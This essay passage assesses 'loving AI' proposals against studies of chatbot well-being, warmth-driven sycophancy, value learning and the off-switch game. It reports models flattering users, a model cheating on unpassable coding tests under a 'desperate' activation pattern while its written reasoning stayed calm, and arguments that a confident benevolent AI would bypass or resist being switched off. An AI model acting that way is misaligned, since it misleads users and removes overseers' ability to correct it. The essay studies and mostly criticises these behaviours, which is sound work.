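Mossbridge's later work on TILT's audio-journal app was more careful. *Smartphone Time Machine* (Mossbridge, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) followed 96 paid users through a 26-day programme. For five days, users did the app's usual exercise, with recorded messages to their past and future selves. For another five, they listened with love to a staff member reading inspirational quotes, as a control task. The software randomly chose which task each person did first.

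Unconditional love rose by 5% of the scale over the study, and overall well-being by 12%. The love questionnaire covered participants' feelings toward themselves, other humans, animals and the device they were using to fill it in.

The results also illustrate the statistical problem with the robot study. Love rose significantly among people who made recordings first, while the increase among people who heard quotes first just missed significance. This time the team compared the groups directly and found no significant difference in love (p > 0.15), so the results don't show that recording works better. The groups differed significantly only in time perspective, meaning how healthily people think about their past and future.

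Everyone had done both tasks by the end, so this doesn't show that recording is useless. But no group did neither task. Before starting, all the users also attended an online session where the researchers led a meditation about being loved by one's future self, and users knew which task the researchers cared about. The researchers think response bias is unlikely to explain the results, but accept that a placebo effect might.

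### Longer trials of emotional chatbots

The Sophia experiments measured people within minutes of a single conversation. The team's vision of robot companions for everyone depends on what happens after weeks or years, and chatbots now provide better evidence about that.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which they reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The 981 participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. OpenAI described the study as pre-registered, meaning the researchers recorded their plan in advance.

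The first version of the paper reported small differences between the groups, including slightly less loneliness among people who used voice, but the revised version reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with real people, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. This doesn't prove that the chatbot isolated them, because people may well talk to it more during a lonely month.

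Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues did not attribute this to the chatbot, because they had no group without one and the holidays or the season might explain the fall. Loving AI also had no such group and had far fewer participants, but its conclusion was much more confident.

Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* describes a 210-person randomised controlled trial at Dartmouth in which a mental-health chatbot reduced symptoms of all three conditions. The trial is better evidence than anything from Loving AI that a machine can help people feel better, though it measured symptoms rather than love.

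### Warmth and sycophancy

A machine that makes people feel accepted may also be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter its users at the expense of truth or their own good. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether training models for warmth makes them more sycophantic. Nature published the final version as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), with an extra control and nearly identical results.

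The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had a language model rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models on the warm replies and gave the original and warm models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. The gap was 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

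Retraining alone could have damaged the models, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models kept most of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on those tests might not notice the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm will cause the problem, and they suggest that training on honest but kind disagreement, like a good therapist's, might avoid it.

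Mossbridge could reasonably reply that love isn't approval. The study defined warmth by how well-meaning a model seems to its users, whereas a machine that really wanted a user's fulfilment would correct a dangerous mistake about medicine. But Loving AI also worked on how the robot seemed to people. In her 2017 account, Mossbridge praised Sophia as close to a "perfect mirror", which, among other things, doesn't judge a person's thoughts or try to fix them. A meditation teacher can respond that way, but it's a bad way to respond to someone who has their dosage wrong.

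Sophia's fixed script limited the danger because it contained few opinions that could change. But in 2023, Mossbridge wrote in Big Think that the team would now connect Sophia to ChatGPT and let it go. In the original sessions, many participants chose to tell Sophia their private thoughts after the second meditation, shortly after the network's sadness readings for them had jumped. If they really were sad, not just neutral, and Sophia had been running on a warm language model, they would have been confiding in it in the state in which Ibrahim and colleagues found such models least reliable.

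## How the proposal compares with value learning and other alignment methods

Mossbridge has written very little about technical methods for giving AI systems good aims. Her *Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a "Binary Stream" System-Designation Approach* (2024) classifies AI systems by ten either-or choices that designers make, often without noticing, such as whether a system has a body or expresses emotion. She mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, but only as an example of "collaborative" AI. One of the ten choices is whether designers intend the system to develop its users' potential, but none concerns how to give a system good aims or whether it would let people switch it off. Any comparison between love and these methods therefore goes beyond what she has argued, and she might dispute it.

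### Wanting someone's good and knowing what it is

People's preferences are hard to write down, so in value learning, designers have a machine infer them from evidence instead of giving it a finished list of aims. In one version, inverse reinforcement learning, the machine estimates which preferences would explain people's behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a game between a human and a robot. Both score points according to the human's preferences, but the robot starts out uncertain about them, so both can score higher if the human teaches and the robot asks questions.

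*Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) points out that a robot that watches a woman drink coffee should learn to want her to have coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Suppose the robot starts with equal odds that she prefers tea or coffee, and assumes that people pick their favourite 80% of the time. It should be 80% confident that she prefers coffee after she picks it once, and 94% confident after she picks it twice. It never becomes certain, so her later choices can still change its estimate.

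Love, if a machine could have it, would explain why the machine cares about a person, but the machine would still need to find out whether she wants coffee and whether coffee is bad for her heart. Value learning helps it find out what she wants, but the designers supply the motive by stipulating that the machine is rewarded when she gets it.

Mossbridge's long definition of unconditional love describes wanting everyone's greatest fulfilment, *whatever that may be*. This comes close to a value learner's assumption that it doesn't yet know what people want. A machine that loved someone in this sense would have to find out what fulfils them, but Mossbridge offers no method for doing so. The Loving AI project didn't leave the question open either. Goertzel and colleagues wanted robot companions to guide people along "appropriate pathways" toward self-actualisation, and they took their idea of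 what counts as higher from Maslow, which people with no interest in self-transcendence may not share.

### A loving utility function

One of Mossbridge's colleagues at IONS did apply love to a standard problem in alignment. Delorme (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety*, imagined a housework robot that might push children aside because they were in the way of its cleaning. The obvious precaution is a kill switch, but Delorme saw a difficulty with each way of programming the robot's attitude to it:

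- If the robot cares only about housework, it has a reason to fight anyone who reaches for the switch, because it can't clean once it is off.
- If the designers reward it for shutting down, it may press the switch itself as soon as it starts up.
- If they make it indifferent, self-replicating machines will probably not pass the trait on, because it does nothing for their offspring.

Delorme's answer is to program unconditional love into the robot's utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes and choose the best action. He credits the idea to some of the scientists at IONS. Delorme, rather than Mossbridge, claims that such an AI, "if it realizes it is not reliable", would press its own kill switch or let humans press it. He grants that nobody knows whether such programming is possible, and he points to Mossbridge's project as an attempt to find out.

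He also suggests that love could mean the belief that "all is one", which a machine might hold as a fact about the world instead of a goal. Facts are easier to program than morals, but a utility function has to rank outcomes, and this belief gives no basis for ranking a clean house above a burnt one.

The bigger problem is the condition "if it realizes it is not reliable". A machine with decent aims would usually stop if it detected that it was about to do harm, so the danger is a machine that is wrong and doesn't detect it.

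### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this problem mathematically. The robot in their game is already about as loving as anyone could ask, because its only aim is the human's good. It has three options:

1. It can act at once and bypass the human.
2. It can announce its plan and wait, so that the human can either allow the plan or switch the robot off.
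3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Say the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, a well-informed human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot should wait because the human knows whether the action is good and it doesn't.

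If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly stops a good action one time in five, then acting is worth 10 and waiting for her is worth only 8 on average. A robot that wants what is best for her will therefore bypass her.

The table adds a case in between, in which the robot is unsure and the human makes mistakes in both directions.

| Robot's belief | Human's mistakes | Act | Wait | Better choice |
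|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure the action is good | none | 2 | 6 | wait |
| 60% sure the action is good | one in five | 2 | 4 | wait |
| certain the action is good | one in five | 10 | 8 | act |

With these payoffs and a human who is right 80% of the time, the robot does better to act once it is more than 80% sure, so it defers only while it trusts her judgement more than its own. Its love is the same in all three rows, so its willingness to stop must come from its uncertainty. Love still matters, because an uncertain robot that didn't care about the human would have no use for her opinion.

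The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be good or bad. A robot that is certain whether the action is good should defer only if the human never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

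A machine should sometimes refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a superintelligence might come to see adults much as we see toddlers, and the more it loved us, the more firmly it would keep us from the switch.

Uncertainty isn't a complete solution either. A robot with too much of it is useless, and one that can learn about people's preferences in other ways might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that somebody has already built a robot that wants only the human's good, a step that Mossbridge's proposal also leaves unexplained. Delorme could repair his version by specifying that the machine loves people and doubts that it knows what is good for them. But people's ability to switch it off safely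 would then depend on its doubt, and he would need to explain how to keep it doubtful as it grows more capable.

### When preferences are bad for us

Value learning has a serious weakness that Mossbridge could point to. A system that watches a compulsive gambler bet every night may infer from his choices that he wants to bet. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) criticises machine learning for often optimising for what people want in the moment, because that is easy to measure, even when it conflicts with what scientists know about human flourishing.

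Asking people about their values doesn't always help. In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023), the psychology researcher Miya Perry describes someone who keeps seeking out abusive relationships. This person might sincerely say they value feeling safe, loved and protected by someone stronger. Perry thinks past experience has distorted what those words mean to them, so a machine that helped them pursue these values would help them get hurt.

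A sister who loved a gambler would look beyond his bets and notice that he hides his bank statements and has twice tried to quit. This is the strongest argument for love as a motive, because love gives her a reason to look past the evidence that is easiest to collect. But a value learner could use the same evidence she finds if its designers didn't limit it to counting bets.

A machine that overrules people's choices for the sake of their fulfilment can do a lot of damage if it has the wrong idea of fulfilment. It might, for example, keep pushing meditation on a man who likes football. Unconditional love might restrain the machine, since Mossbridge holds that people don't have to change to be worth loving. But her definition also includes wanting people's greatest fulfilment, and she doesn't say which should take priority when accepting people as they are conflicts with wanting their fulfilment.

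### Care in current guidelines

Current chatbots learn from people in a cruder way than either theory recommends. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's answers, engineers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This is a form of value learning that uses people's approval as a proxy for their values. Researchers attribute sycophancy partly to this method, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread complaints that it flattered users.

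Companies therefore also write down how their models should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both include care in their guidelines, but neither relies on it to keep a model under control. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks for genuine care for users' long-term well-being and generally prefers good judgement to rigid rules. Yet it gives priority to not undermining human oversight, reasoning that training is imperfect and may leave Claude with bad values that Claude can't detect. This is close to the reasoning in the off-switch game. OpenAI's published equivalent, the Model Spec, has listed care among five values since October 2026, but its foundation is faithfulness to human intent.

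Mossbridge is right that rules can't cover every situation. Anthropic makes the same point in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), and explains that a model may fill the gaps with what it learned about human behavior from its training text, which contains a great deal of love but also panic and spite.

### Emotion inside a language model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), the full study behind Anthropic's summary. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity across its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This left a pattern characteristic of that emotion, such as love or desperation,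 which they could add to or subtract from the model's activity to see what changed.

Adding the "loving" pattern made the model more sycophantic. One test message came from someone who believed their paintings predicted disasters. The unaltered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to check, while the more "loving" version called the paintings a "profound gift". Subtracting the pattern reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. This fits the earlier finding that training a model for warmth makes it less reliable.

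The "loving" pattern was also highly active when a user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because the chatbot understood them better. The finished model told the user plainly that it was concerned, so love does not necessarily make a machine flatter people.

The results on desperation are more relevant to the difference between having an emotion and expressing it. The researchers gave the model programming tests that it couldn't pass honestly. As they turned the "desperate" pattern up from its lowest setting to its highest, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In some cases the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while it cheated. An internal pattern can therefore drive a model's behavior without showing in its words, and researchers can detect that pattern. Looking for such patterns is a more promising way to find care in a machine than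 the trust and intuition that Mossbridge resorted to.

However, the "loving" pattern represents the *concept* of love and becomes active for a character in a story as well as for the chatbot itself, so it is not yet what they should look for. A novelist can similarly draw on a good understanding of love to write a wedding scene without feeling love at the time. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, though the model might keep track of one in other ways, and they do not claim that it feels anything.

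Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that such a model has a limited kind of emotional organisation but no character. On this account, character would require a continuous history, a stable sense of self, and something like a body to regulate, so that things could go well or badly for the machine itself. A safe machine may not need all of this, since it might protect people reliably without having anything at stake. But Zare is right to judge alignment by whether a machine's dispositions stay stable when its circumstances and incentives change, which researchers can't learn from a kind reply in a single conversation.

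Mossbridge calls sentience a "wildcard" that doesn't necessarily make a being's impact good or bad, so proof that a machine had feelings wouldn't show that it was benevolent.

### Maternal instincts and other proposals

The best-known call for loving AI came from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that companies should give their models "maternal instincts". *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his argument that any smart AI agent will try to stay alive and get more control, so people can't count on dominating it. The only case Hinton knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. According to *Entrepreneur*, he admitted that he didn't know how to build maternal instincts into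 AI.

A baby has quite limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but it can't refuse a vaccination. Hinton has also said that "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026), which he meant as a reason to prefer AI mothers to AI assistants. For anyone worried about being able to shut an AI down, the remark is a reason to prefer assistants, because an assistant can be fired.

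Hinton expected most of these AI mothers to keep their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This is reassuring only if the instinct is right, because a machine with a slightly wrong idea of motherhood would have the same reason to protect that idea from correction. Hinton has since come to doubt that a protective drive would last in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

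The LessWrong essay on loving superintelligence is more pessimistic about this. It predicts that the superintelligences best at surviving will outlast the others, so any definition of love we supply will eventually fade. The essay recommends encouraging early systems to think centuries ahead, in the hope that they will come to identify with all life. This depends on far-sighted self-interest resembling love, but a farmer can plan far ahead for pigs he intends to slaughter. The approach also still faces the objection that somebody must specify what the machine loves, because "all life" includes insects as well as people.

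Lielens, in *A case for robust AI benevolence rather than human control*, argues that something like parental care would hold up better than obedience as AI becomes more autonomous. LessWrong's moderators delisted the post for breaking the forum's policy on machine-written text, but a commenter raised a good objection, asking what would happen if GPT-4o decided that praise was good for people and began flattering them against their will. A benevolent machine with that belief would have no reason to stop, while an obedient one would at least stop when told to.

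*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* reviews several motivations that designers might give an AGI and tentatively favours a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". Such a machine would be unpleasant to talk to, but it would tell the painter about coincidences.

Perry rejects the goal of making AI benevolent, because it hands machines moral decisions that belong to people and assumes that human values are fixed enough to copy. She would rather build tools that help people understand themselves. In her example, a young man called Jimmy comes home miserable because a girl didn't laugh at his jokes, and tells his chatbot diary that everything sucks. The chatbot asks him to recall five or six other times he felt this way and look for what they have in common. Over time he starts to see "I'm not worth people's time" as a habit of thought instead of a fact, and the chatbot can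 help him do this without loving him or knowing what is good for him.

Sophia's meditation script is more like this diary than like Hinton's mother, so Perry's objection barely applies to Mossbridge's hope that machines can help people love. The objection does count against putting love in the machine, but her alternative works only for AI that leaves the decisions to Jimmy. Companies already sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and those agents will pursue some aim whether or not anyone has chosen it well.
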